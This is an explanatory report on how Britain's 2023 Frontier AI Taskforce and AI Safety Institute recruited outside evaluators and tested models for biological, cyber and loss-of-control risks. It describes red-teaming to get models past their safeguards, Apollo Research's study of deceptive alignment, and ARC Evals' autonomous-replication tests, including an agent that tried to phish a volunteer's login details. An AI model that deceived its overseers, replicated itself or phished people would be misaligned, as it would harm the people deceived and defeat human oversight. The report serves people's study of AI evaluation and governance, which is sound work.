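# How borrowed evaluators shaped which AI risks governments chose to test in 2023

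## Why did governments need outside evaluators in 2023?

In 2023 the British government built a team inside its science department to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. The government employed almost no specialists in these models, so it hired researchers from companies and universities, took others on secondment and signed up outside organisations as partners. Many of these borrowed evaluators came from the AI safety community, a network of researchers, non-profits and funders concerned mainly with severe or existential risk from advanced AI. Fewer were AI ethics researchers, who study discrimination, labour, privacy and accountability in AI systems already in use.

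The models were mostly large language models, such as the one behind ChatGPT. Developers train these programs on huge amounts of text so that they can write replies to requests. The government called the most capable general-purpose models "frontier AI", though the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that people dispute the term.

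### What an evaluation involves

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The tester gives the model inputs, collects the outputs and checks them against some goal. Usually the evaluator or the developer sets that goal, according to *Under the radar?* (2024), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that works on AI and society. The institute interviewed 16 experts and found no standard methods and no consensus on what "evaluation" means. Some people use the word only for tests of the model itself, while others include studies of how products built on the model affect users and society.

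Who runs the test therefore matters more than it would in a mature field. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the research, describes communities that work separately and use the same terms to mean different things. A regulator who asks for a "capability evaluation" wants to know whether a system is safe to release, while a company considering buying the system wants to know whether it can take over a particular task. For its own purposes, the British department defined an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties that gives no pass or fail and has no power over whether the developer releases the model.

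In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (2024), or AISI, the body into which the government's team had by then grown, listed four techniques.

- Automated question sets give a broad but shallow reading of what a model knows. AISI's staff compared how a series of models from 2021 to 2023 answered 101 questions on microbiology.
- Red-teaming means having people try to make a model behave harmfully in order to find its weaknesses. AISI and the British company Faculty tried various ways of getting models to ignore their built-in safeguards.
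- Human uplift studies measure how much better a person does a task with a model than with existing tools such as web search. The AI Safety Institute later likened them to randomised controlled trials, in which novices or computer science undergraduates attempt a potentially harmful task with AI and researchers measure whether it helped them.
- Agent evaluations test models that can plan over many steps and use tools such as a web browser with little supervision. In one demonstration, researchers told an agent to steal a volunteer student's login details and gave it no other input.

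An uplift study differs from a quiz because it compares the model with web search. A quiz can show that a model answers dangerous questions correctly, but not whether a search engine would have given the same answers just as quickly, in which case the model adds nothing to the danger.

Most of these methods can test for many kinds of harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that evaluators can look for bias with both standard question sets and red-teaming. Only the uplift study, as AISI defined it, assumes a wrongdoer, because it tests what a "bad actor" could do with the model's help. Choosing a technique therefore did not determine which risks to test, and someone had to decide that separately.

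### Catastrophic capabilities and present harms

The dispute over the British tests concerns two kinds of risk. A catastrophic capability is a model ability that could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or acting beyond human control. Present harms are those that deployed AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions, privacy violations and misinformation.

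The UK government's formal remit was broad, so it was not the cause if testing turned out narrow. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a press release of 2 November 2023, promised work on everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, which it called the most unlikely but extreme risk. The department's definition of AI safety was wider still, covering physical, psychological, social and economic harms to individuals and whole nations.

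The line between the two sorts of risk also blurs for particular abilities, such as persuasion. In its November 2023 plan for AISI, the department listed persuasion both among "dual-use capabilities", next to chemical and biological science and large-scale disinformation campaigns, and among "societal impacts", next to privacy harms and biased outputs. Three months later AISI put the ability to persuade or deceive people under a third heading, autonomous systems. AISI also described a test in which a model invented a convincing social media persona that could be used to spread disinformation, and classed it as misuse, within its research on malicious cyber capabilities. Counts of the early tests by official heading therefore depend a good deal on how the tests were classified.

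Both documents treat biased output as a societal impact, and no one proposed it as a route to catastrophe. What happened to the work on bias is therefore better evidence of the government's priorities than what happened to the work on persuasion or disinformation.

### One researcher, then 150 years

Before 2023 the companies that built the most advanced models also did most of the testing. The department reported that only a small number of private organisations evaluated such models at all, and that neither governments nor outsiders could verify what the companies found. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the government's team, complained that companies were "marking their own homework". The department also argued for a public tester because tests that touch on national security require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have. But a government that knows about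 weapons programmes still needs people who know how to probe a language model, and the British government had almost none.

Hogarth wrote in the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), as the team was by then called, that the department employed roughly 1,500 civil servants when he arrived in June 2023. Only one of them was a frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience. That researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join in April. In the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), Hogarth gave Rajkumar's post as AI policy adviser to the Secretary of State, which suggests that the department employed nobody whose main job was to test models.

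Hiring was slow because machine learning salaries had risen sharply, and the leading companies also offered researchers prestige and much larger computers. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, published on 30 October 2023, that "we can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission". A mission will appeal most to people who already believe in it. That is a reason to look at where the recruits came from, though it does not prove that they shared one view of AI risk.

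To show progress, Hogarth added up his researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI, and he presented the total as the measure by which the team would hold itself accountable. The total was 3 years in June, passed 50 after eleven weeks and reached 150 by the end of October. In February 2024 AISI reported over 165 years for two dozen researchers, or about seven years each.

The team's total years of experience is a reasonable measure of whether the state could now hold a technical conversation with the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a scholarly history of British AI policy, records that AISI's hires from top AI labs impressed people in the industry. But the total does not show what the experience was in. Five years spent studying deception in language models would count, but neither progress report gives a rule for deciding whether five years spent auditing recruitment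 software for discrimination would too. Hogarth did name some of the places his first recruits came from. Two were companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and three were AI safety research groups: the Center for Human Compatible AI, Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety. By October the team had also taken on a specialist in social harms, which the total does not show either.

The starting figure of "one frontier AI researcher" reflects a real shortage of people who had worked closely with the newest models, but Britain had more people who understood how AI systems affect people. When the department planned its tests of societal impacts, it named existing British work to build on, including work at the government's own Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

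Other governments were also short of such people. At the November summit, the participating governments planned to invest in public testing capability and explore skills exchanges and secondments, according to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on the session.

### From taskforce to institute

The team became a testing body only later. On 24 April 2023 ministers announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the one that had procured Covid-19 vaccines. "Foundation model" means roughly the same as the large general-purpose models described above. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* set out a mainly economic purpose: "sovereign" national capability, wide adoption across the economy and better public services. The money was to go into infrastructure and public service procurement, with the first pilots due within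 six months. The plan included safety chiefly as a way to give businesses and the public enough confidence to adopt the technology.

Seven weeks later, the emphasis had shifted to safety. On 12 June, in *PM London Tech Week speech*, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak (2023) described the same £100 million as more funding for AI safety than any other government was providing, and announced that Britain would host the first global summit on the subject. The government appointed Hogarth on 18 June. Its announcement, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, listed safety research before the summit as a key focus of the coming months and stated that Hogarth had agreed to sell personal holdings in companies that build foundation models or tools for making them safe.

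On 7 September the Taskforce took the name Frontier AI Taskforce. In a report that also named the first partner organisations, Hogarth attributed the change to "potentially significant frontier risks" and gave cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples. World leaders and company executives met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, and on the second day Sunak launched AISI as the Taskforce's permanent successor. The new institute kept the research and testing. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported for a civil service magazine that the core of the April plan, finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British AI capability, went back to the department as policy work. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute.

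Ministers had begun to describe the Taskforce as a safety project by mid-June, when the department still had only one researcher. Hogarth did not announce the partners until September.

### Testing by permission

Even a well-staffed team can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides access to it, and no British law required that. In the June speech Sunak said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised "early or priority access" for research and safety purposes. The following week, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that it was unclear what the companies had pledged to share. Hogarth was writing of "deep model access" in September, and at the end of October he was still working with the companies "to secure" it.

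At the Bletchley summit, a wider group of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies backed collaboration on testing new models, before and after release, for national security, safety and societal risks. Landi (2023), in *AI Safety Institute will make UK a 'global hub', Rishi Sunak says*, reported that the agreement was still voluntary, and that Sunak thought binding requirements would probably be needed later but did not want to wait for them.

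Accounts differ on how well this worked. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) claimed, based on press reports, that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI access to their latest models before release. Hogarth wrote the following week of "real engagement" from the leading companies, and said that AISI had already tested one unnamed frontier model before its release. Both accounts could be true. Testing has remained voluntary. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, found that developers were still under no binding rule to submit models, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) found that Parliament had passed no law on the matter by early 2026. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) credits AISI's access before release to the trust it has built with the companies.

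Relying on companies' goodwill can shape the tests themselves. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company struggled to get access. Those who got access could usually send requests to the model and read its replies, but not see the training data. That is enough to ask a set of microbiology questions and run some tests of bias, but not to trace a bias back to its source in the data. The department had nevertheless listed analysing training data for bias among the research AISI might do.

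AISI said that it chose its first subjects by concentrating on risks that were "significant and plausible", and on areas where it had built the necessary skill in-house or could find a partner who had it. The second condition meant that the supply of evaluators helped to set the agenda. It is harder to say how much, because the government also chose the evaluators, and may have chosen them for risks it already had in mind. The question is whether the British state would have tested for different risks if ministers had kept the same money, deadline and access to models, but had borrowed their specialists from a different field.

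## Who were the borrowed evaluators, and what could they test?

The Taskforce named eleven partner organisations before the Bletchley summit. It announced six on 7 September 2023, three more in October and the last two on 30 October. In a later summary, the AI Safety Institute counted six new partnerships after September, but the government named only five. Four of the eleven came from the AI safety community. The other seven were a biosecurity consultancy, a cybersecurity firm, two AI companies, a defence and policy research organisation and two non-profits that work on how society governs technology.

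The government described each partner in a sentence or two, so its announcements are better evidence of what the Frontier AI Taskforce wanted from a group than of how good the group was at it. Eight of the descriptions appear in the Taskforce's progress reports. *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (Dean, 2023) reprints the October announcement, which covers Advai, Faculty and Gryphon Scientific.

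| Partner | Origin | Speciality | Task the government announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (later METR) | AI safety community | Tests for catastrophic risk, including autonomous replication | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" before the summit |
| Redwood Research | AI safety community | AI safety research | Help advance the same agenda as ARC Evals |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety community | Safety research and support for policymakers | Connect the Taskforce with the wider scientific community |
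| Apollo Research | AI safety community | Deceptive behaviour and the inner workings of language models | Study the potential loss of human control over AI |
| RAND | Defence and policy research | National security analysis | Help advance the same agenda as ARC Evals |
| Gryphon Scientific | Biosecurity research | Public health, biodefence and homeland security | Identify whether language models could drive rapid progress in the life sciences |
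| Trail of Bits | Security firm | Cybersecurity research and consulting | Study risks where cybersecurity and frontier AI meet |
| Faculty | AI firm | Applied AI, including work for the NHS and the Home Office | Find out how far language models improve a novice "bad actor's" abilities |
| Advai | AI firm | Finding weaknesses in AI systems | Research the vulnerabilities of frontier AI systems |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Governance non-profit | New ways of governing technology | Help develop social evaluations of frontier models |
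| OpenMined | Governance non-profit | Open-source tools for managing access to data and models | Build infrastructure for safety research across organisations |

### Different risks came from different professions

The safety groups mainly supplied tests of autonomy and deception. ARC Evals worked on autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help. Apollo Research looked for dangerous failures such as "deceptive alignment", in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while they are watching but would act on different ones later. A deceptive model would give reassuring answers, so an evaluator who only reads its answers could miss the deception. This is one reason Apollo also tried to interpret what happens inside models.

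The evaluators for biology and cybersecurity came largely from elsewhere. Gryphon Scientific, a research and consulting company, had worked on biodefence with the US government and others. Trail of Bits helped organisations defend their computer systems. Heidy Khlaaf, who led its work for the Taskforce, specialised in checking software for safety-critical systems, where a fault can injure or kill people. While at OpenAI, she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. In her field, "safety" meant showing that software does what its specification requires, a much older concern than the fear of losing control of AI.

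Faculty and Advai had government connections of their own. Faculty had worked with the British government for nearly a decade and had helped the Home Office detect Islamic State propaganda online. In a press release about its partnership with the Frontier AI Taskforce, Advai traced its growth to Ministry of Defence contracts.

Some tests of catastrophic capability came from outside the AI safety community. A minister who distrusted that community could still have bought tests of biological and cyber misuse from companies that already served governments. Tests of whether a model could escape human control would have been much harder to find, because all the partners that offered them came from that community.

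RAND fits this division less neatly because it had long advised governments on defence, but the Taskforce gave it no separate subject. The Taskforce announced RAND's and Redwood's roles in the same sentence, saying they would help with the agenda that ARC Evals was working on. Two groups with different histories could evidently agree on what to test.

### What ARC Evals had already done

ARC Evals' record suited a government that wanted to act quickly. By September 2023, it had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to evaluate their systems for "autonomous replication and adaptation" before release. This form of agent evaluation also tests adaptation, meaning whether the model can cope when its circumstances change.

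The Taskforce announced the partnership eight weeks before the summit. In that time, a new team would normally have to decide what to measure, design tasks, persuade a company to grant access and learn how the model behaved. ARC Evals had already done this with two of the three companies that had promised Sunak early access, so the British team could start with an existing method and people the companies already knew.

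The Frontier AI Taskforce expected that in the first half of 2024 a handful of companies would finish training models that could be significantly more capable than any available in 2023. That helps explain why it asked ARC Evals to assess risks "just beyond the frontier". But a method designed for existing models could only be a starting point for judging models that nobody had yet built. The government reported that ARC Evals had carried out the earlier tests, though it gave no evidence of how reliable they were.

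Readiness does not explain the rest of the programme either. The Taskforce paid Trail of Bits to develop cyber evaluations, so it was willing to commission tests that did not yet exist. Standard question sets for bias were already available, though they had not been designed for a summit demonstration of the newest models. The deadline made ARC Evals attractive, but it does not explain why the Taskforce wanted to test autonomy.

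Hogarth had argued that evaluations should come from "a neutral third party". ARC Evals, a non-profit outside the companies, fitted that description better than a developer's own staff. But it had grown out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose co-founder Paul Christiano sat on the Taskforce's advisory board. The announcements do not show whether he had any part in choosing ARC Evals.

### Short contracts without open competition

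Procurement records show that the Taskforce bought outside help quickly. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's database of public contracts, lists a £164,700 contract with Trail of Bits for "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities". The contract began on 24 July, five weeks after Hogarth's appointment and more than six weeks before the Taskforce named any partner. Another notice lists £88,000 for the same work from 4 to 18 September.

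The next contract with Trail of Bits was worth £406,100. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) framed the work as a matter of national security in the contract's title, *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). DSIT's *Framework Award Form* set the contract to run from 18 September to 30 October, two days before the summit, and allowed an extension of up to four weeks. The published copy omits the detailed prices.

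Faculty received the largest single contract of the period, worth £487,325 according to DSIT's *AI Safety Research Services*. The Contracts Finder entry dates it from 5 September to 3 November and links to the government's page about the summit. The two smaller awards, which both ended on 20 November, were worth £122,870 (Advai) and £52,776 (Gryphon), according to separate Contracts Finder notices.

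These six contracts came to about £1.32 million, and Trail of Bits received half of it. The department awarded the Faculty contract and the largest Trail of Bits contract without a call for competition. It relied on a rule that allows this when only one supplier can do the work "owing to technical reasons", but did not give the reasons in the notices. Advai and Gryphon also received direct awards. The two earlier Trail of Bits contracts came through an existing framework agreement, under which a department can buy directly or hold a small competition among approved suppliers.

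A direct award saves time, which mattered with a fixed deadline, but it also keeps rivals from proposing a different test for the same money. An open competition to measure "the most serious risks of language models", for example, might have drawn bids from people who study discrimination or fraud. The department instead specified cyber capabilities, or a "unique capability" that it believed a particular company had, so it had largely decided what would be tested before the work began.

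These sums cannot show how spending on catastrophic capabilities compared with spending on social harms. They cover only four companies among the eleven partners, and the Taskforce also used secondments and looser forms of collaboration. A partner without a listed contract may still have received payment. A company's first fee was also a poor guide to how much the government would later rely on it. Gryphon had the smallest contract in 2023, but Contracts Finder (2024) lists another direct award to it, worth £392,486.78, for research to support AISI between January and April 2024.

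### The named recruits and advisers

The Taskforce named some people to work on its research and others to advise it. A minister told the UK Parliament that the seven members of the advisory board would "guide and shape" the Taskforce's work, so their backgrounds matter even though most of them would never run a test.

The last column of the table lists the expertise the government cited for each person. "Catastrophic" includes national security and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "General" means the government did not tie the person's expertise to either sort of risk.

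| Person | Background | Role | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Head of a machine learning group at Oxford | Research director | General |
| David Krueger | Cambridge researcher in deep learning and AI alignment | Consultant on the research programme before the summit | Catastrophic |
| Jade Leung | Led OpenAI's work on governing artificial general intelligence | Member of the team | Catastrophic |
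| Rumman Chowdhury | Head of Humane Intelligence; formerly led Twitter's machine learning ethics team | Work on safety infrastructure and societal impacts | Social harms |
| Yoshua Bengio | Pioneer of deep learning and Turing Award winner | Adviser | General |
| Paul Christiano | Co-founder of ARC; formerly led OpenAI's language model alignment team | Adviser | Catastrophic |
| Matt Collins | Deputy National Security Adviser | Adviser | Catastrophic |
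| Anne Keast-Butler | Director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Adviser | Catastrophic |
| Alex van Someren | Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security | Adviser | Catastrophic |
| Helen Stokes-Lampard | Family doctor and chair of the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges | Adviser | General |
| Matt Clifford | Technology investor and the Prime Minister's joint representative for the summit | Vice-chair of the advisory board | General |

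Cyber-attacks may have been a priority when Gal was appointed. Security on Screen, which reprinted the September press release, reported that he and Krueger would build a team to investigate "frontier AI risks such as cyber-attacks". Gal's field was broad enough to cover many other subjects. Leung's background was in rules and safety procedures for advanced AI, so she could advise on what should follow from a test, but the announcement did not describe her as someone who designed tests.

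Unlike the language model researchers, the three security officials knew which threats the state already worried about and could help judge whether a model's answer would be useful to a terrorist or a hostile government.

Nobody on the board specialised mainly in discrimination, privacy or employment. Stokes-Lampard came closest to speaking for people affected by AI in daily life, because she had seen how conversational tools could influence medical diagnosis. Specialists in other present harms were available. Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members* reported that the Trades Union Congress, Britain's federation of trade unions, launched its own AI taskforce the same week. That taskforce was to bring together specialists in law, technology and human resources to press for workers' rights.

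### Counting the expertise

The partners can be sorted by the task the government announced for each. Where it announced no separate task, the fairest guide is the agenda to which it attached the group. By this measure, seven of the eleven worked on catastrophic capabilities: ARC Evals, Redwood, Apollo, RAND, Gryphon, Trail of Bits and Faculty. One, the Collective Intelligence Project, worked on social harms. The other three had tasks that could serve either purpose or involved no testing.

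Several of these placements could be disputed. The Center for AI Safety is not one of the seven because its task was to liaise with scientists, but it would be an eighth if classified by its expertise. Its stated concern with "societal-scale risks" refers to the size of the harm, not to the societal impacts that the government listed beside bias. Advai was to look for vulnerabilities, and the same weakness in a model's safeguards might let a user obtain either instructions for a weapon or racist abuse. OpenMined's own announcement described infrastructure for researchers but no test of any particular risk.

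There are also reasons to exclude four of the seven organizations in the larger group. Redwood and RAND had no task of their own. Faculty's "bad actor" might have been planning anything from a fraud to a biological attack. Gryphon's task, read literally, was to find out whether language models could speed up the life sciences, which would benefit medicine. Excluding all four, on the strictest reading, reduces the count from seven against one to three against one. The imbalance remains, but its size depends heavily on how one interprets a few brief descriptions.

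Of the eleven named recruits and advisers, six had expertise related to catastrophic capabilities, one had expertise in social harms, and four had general expertise. Counting Stokes-Lampard's medical experience as knowledge of present harms would raise the social harms total to two. Collins had also worked on online harms as a civil servant, but the government appointed him from a national security post.

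The balance looks different among the people who were to do the research. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, were to join the Taskforce on secondment to help develop its social evaluations. They and Chowdhury were three of the six people named to work within or alongside the research team; the others were Gal, Krueger and Leung. Chowdhury had led the largest public red-teaming event for generative AI that year, at the DEF CON hacker convention. The Taskforce could therefore call on people who knew how to test for bias.

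Those six were not typical of the team, though. Most of its researchers remained unnamed, and the employers Hogarth mentioned in September were AI companies and safety groups. Two of those groups, Redwood and the Center for AI Safety, were also partners, so they supplied both staff and outside help. When Hogarth summed up the partners' expertise on 30 October, he mentioned biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour, but not social evaluation. Yet the same progress report listed societal harm as one of the four subjects for the Taskforce's summit demonstrations, alongside misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

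## How were biological, cyber and autonomy risks tested, and what did the tests show?

On 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit, the British team gave ten-minute demonstrations of the risks it had been studying. Two days earlier, the Frontier AI Taskforce had predicted that these would be the most compelling and nuanced presentations of frontier AI risk by any government to date. But in February 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that the demonstrations were meant to show a broad audience the state of the field and hint at what the next models might do, and that their purpose "was not to present robust evaluations research".

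According to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament, the demonstrations and a government discussion paper informed the people at the summit, who recognised misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability as particularly pressing. The statement does not separate the effect of the demonstrations from that of the paper.

AISI's February paper is the main public account of this work. It covers the team's pre-summit research on misuse, its demonstrations of autonomy at the summit, and a test of bias. The paper gives results but few details, because AISI keeps its methods confidential to stop anyone from gaming the tests. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat most of the government's own work, though RAND, ARC Evals, Apollo Research and Redwood Research published fuller accounts of theirs.

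### What a score of 60% in microbiology means

The team's own researchers produced the biology result. On their 101 microbiology questions, the accuracy of language models rose from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. AISI used this rise to support its forecast that, if the trend held, future models would probably be much more capable in the subjects that worried the government. The Taskforce had also hired Gryphon Scientific to study language models in the life sciences, but AISI credits no finding to the company in its paper.

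With only 101 questions, the score depends partly on which questions happened to be chosen. The usual measure of this effect is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n) for a proportion p and n questions. For a score of 60% on 101 questions, it is √(0.24/101), or about 4.9 percentage points. About 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure, so the margin of error is roughly ±10 points, and the model's real accuracy on questions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

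The rise from 5% to 60% is far too large to be explained by chance. The margin of error matters more when comparing two models of the same age, since a lead of five points on 101 questions could easily be chance. The calculation also assumes that the questions were a random sample from a larger set, and AISI did not explain how it chose them. If the team had picked questions that older models got wrong, for example, the rise would look steeper than it was for microbiology as a whole. Accuracy had risen 55 points in two years and could rise only 40 more, so the trend could not continue at the same pace for long.

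The bigger difficulty is that a knowledge score does not measure uplift. A novice might answer 55% of the questions with a search engine and 60% with the model, an uplift of five percentage points. Another novice, who is worse at searching, might answer 10% with the search engine and 60% with the model, an uplift of 50 points. The model's own score is 60% in both cases, so a government cannot work out the uplift from that score alone.

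Both novices in this example also accept whatever the model tells them, including the 40% that is wrong. If a task depends on five facts, and the model has an independent 60% chance of getting each one right, a user who trusts every answer will have all five correct only about 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and a careful user would check some of the answers, though checking takes time and novices have less of the skill it requires.

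In separate research, AISI compared models with web search. In many cases the two gave users broadly the same level of information, although the model was sometimes faster. AISI thought models might do better than search in some specific cases because they can coach a user and help when something goes wrong. It also warned that models were frequently wrong and could leave a novice worse off. The published summary includes no scores or number of participants, so it is hard to know how much weight to give either the possible advantages or the warning.

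### RAND's experiment on planning an attack

RAND, one of the Taskforce's partners, ran a controlled comparison to test whether the models of summer 2023 helped people plan a biological attack better than the internet alone. It published the numbers in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). The study used no classified information, and nobody needed a security clearance to take part. An outside body could therefore do at least this part of the work without the knowledge that, the British government argued, such tests need and only a state has.

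Each team of three researchers played a hostile group in one of four invented scenarios. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, with up to 80 hours of work per person. In every scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model the study calls LLM A, and one had the internet and another model, LLM B. RAND randomly assigned the 12 teams in this main comparison.

Eight experts then scored the plans, four judging the biology and four the operations. Two worked for RAND and two had ties to Gryphon Scientific, so half the judges were connected to Taskforce partners. They gave provisional scores, met for two days to discuss their differences and then submitted final scores. The scale ran from 1, for an unworkable plan, to 9, for one without flaws.

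RAND combined the biology and operations scores by multiplying them and taking the square root, on the reasoning that an attack needs both parts to work. This penalises lopsided plans. A plan that scores 3 on both gets a 3 overall, while one that scores 5 and 1 gets only 2.2, even though its ordinary average is also 3. The combined scores for the 12 main teams were as follows.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
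|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, the eight teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than the four without. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. The result therefore gives no sign that the models helped or hurt.

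With so few teams, though, the study could easily have missed a real effect. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about one point, but would have needed a sample ten times as large to detect one of 0.22. Their published statistics imply a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1.2 points to a gain of about 0.8. A gain of 0.8 would be noticeable when the average plan scores between 3 and 4.

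The low scores are better evidence than the comparison between teams with and without a model. No plan from either group reached a score that RAND labelled satisfactory, which supports the modest conclusion that these models did not turn these teams into competent planners. RAND went further and concluded that planning such an attack was beyond the models of the time. But it also acknowledged that its participants might have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, or that the exercise might have been too artificial to produce a workable plan. Either problem would produce the same low scores even if the models were dangerous.

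Interviews and chat records help explain the scores. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and most of the teams that had it used ordinary searches instead. LLM B refused less often, but having to check its answers slowed its users down. Some of the null result may therefore reflect the models' safeguards rather than a lack of knowledge. AISI's work with Faculty found that people with fairly little skill could get past such safeguards, so a study with more persistent users might have had a different result.

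Two of RAND's three further teams consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Both had a model to help them, and their plans ranked worst and third-worst of all 15. RAND had no similar team working without a model, so nobody can tell whether the models helped these novices. This is a serious gap, because the usual fear about language models is that they will help people who lack expertise.

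The third extra team, whose members were skilled at getting round safeguards, scored highest, at 5.24. But it started late, and only four experts scored its plan. The plan was also not included in the formal discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. RAND attributed the team's success in biology to diligent reading of published research, and found that its skill with models had made no difference.

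Walsh (2024), reviewing the study in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that the people on a team probably matter more than whether they have a chatbot. He thought RAND might have overstated its case in publicly claiming that language models do not increase the risk of an attack, since the study covered only planning. The laboratory work that follows would probably be harder. Walsh also criticised RAND for not naming the two models. RAND withheld the names so that readers would not draw conclusions about the risk of any one product, but without them other researchers cannot check whether a particular successor does better.

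Walsh compared the study with one by OpenAI, in which people worked alone to find the information needed for a single scenario. OpenAI reported "at most a mild uplift" from GPT-4, its leading model. Critics objected to a statistical correction, because without it the difference would have counted as significant. The scoring was also strict, since participants who missed an early step got no credit for getting later ones right. Both teams were careful and tried to measure much the same danger, but a reader could reasonably dispute what either study's numbers meant. In a later RAND publication, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that newer models could already guide a motivated user.

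### Cyber-attacks, scored by experts

Specialists at Trail of Bits divided a cyber-attack into stages and each stage into tasks, such as finding a weakness in a system or getting data out of it. They then scored the model's performance on each task against an expert's.

Splitting up an attack this way is useful because a model may be good at one task and bad at the next, which a single score for "hacking" would hide. It also lets a government see which parts of an attack might become easier first and put its defences there. But an attacker has to get through every stage, and separate scores do not show whether anyone could carry out the tasks in sequence.

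AISI concluded that there "may be a limited number of tasks" in which the models then in use could make a novice more capable or faster. The evidence for this cautious claim was indirect. The scores relied on experts' judgement, and AISI acknowledged that nobody had compared them with the results of people working without a model. Comparing a model with experts shows how far it falls short of a professional, but not whether it helps a novice.

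AISI's paper does not give the scores, although Trail of Bits received about half the money in the government's listed contracts for 2023. The only concrete example in that part of the paper is the invented social media persona, which AISI said a user could multiply into thousands with little effort. Such personas could help a disinformation campaign, but the example is weak evidence about whether a novice could break into a computer.

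AISI later commissioned RAND to make the kind of comparison that had been missing. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026) is a human uplift study of people below expert level.

### Agents that act on their own

The summit demonstrations on loss of control all drew on work by AI safety groups: ARC Evals (called METR by the time AISI's paper came out), Apollo Research and Redwood Research. The government relied on evaluators from that community most heavily for this risk, and the ARC Evals method it used was already public. Barnes (2023), in *ARC Evals new report*, had announced the results by 4 August, about five weeks before the Taskforce named the group as a partner.

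The fullest account is *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a December 2023 paper in which Kinniment, Sato and colleagues tested agents for autonomous replication and adaptation. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the Taskforce, was a co-author.

A language model by itself only produces text, so the researchers wrote programs, known as "scaffolding", that let it run code, read and write files and browse the internet. A model combined with its scaffolding is called an agent. The team built four agents from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and set them 12 tasks. The easiest was to find information in a file. Harder ones included making a phone call through an online service and setting up another language model on a rented server. The most advanced was to train a language model further.

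Four agents each attempted 12 tasks. Nine of the 48 pairings ended in success, all on the same four tasks, and the agents made some progress on several of the other tasks. ARC Evals concluded that casual users of these versions of GPT-4 and Claude were very unlikely to get close to autonomous replication, at least without training the models further.

The researchers chose 12 tasks, almost all of which an agent would need to be able to do before it could replicate on its own. The test is therefore better at ruling out the ability than at proving it. An agent that fails eight of the tasks is probably not close to replicating, but one that passes all 12 might still fail in the real world, where companies close suspicious accounts and the agent could run out of money.

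Even where the tests ruled something out, they did so only for these particular agents. ARC Evals thought better scaffolding would make the agents more capable, and it had direct evidence that training also mattered. The public version of GPT-4 completed three more tasks than an earlier version, although OpenAI had trained it to be more helpful and less harmful, not to be better at replication. Kinniment and colleagues therefore did not claim that their results showed a limit on what future models could do.

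At the summit, the government used the phishing task from this suite, in which the agent tries to trick a volunteer student into giving up his login details. In the example ARC Evals published, the agent looked up a different person with the same name and put the wrong details in its email. It also made an unconvincing login page and then got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web host's site. A human supervised each step, and the researchers did not let the agent email anyone outside their organisation or put its pages online.

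AISI's account of the demonstration makes the agent look slightly more capable. AISI reported that in one instance the agent researched the student accurately and drafted a suitable email, but failed to finish setting up an email account to send it from. ARC Evals had given its agent an email account from the start, so AISI was probably describing a different run, perhaps from the unpublished work that ARC Evals also contributed. Neither attempt succeeded, and AISI acknowledged that current agents regularly got stuck and did not do a good enough job to fool people.

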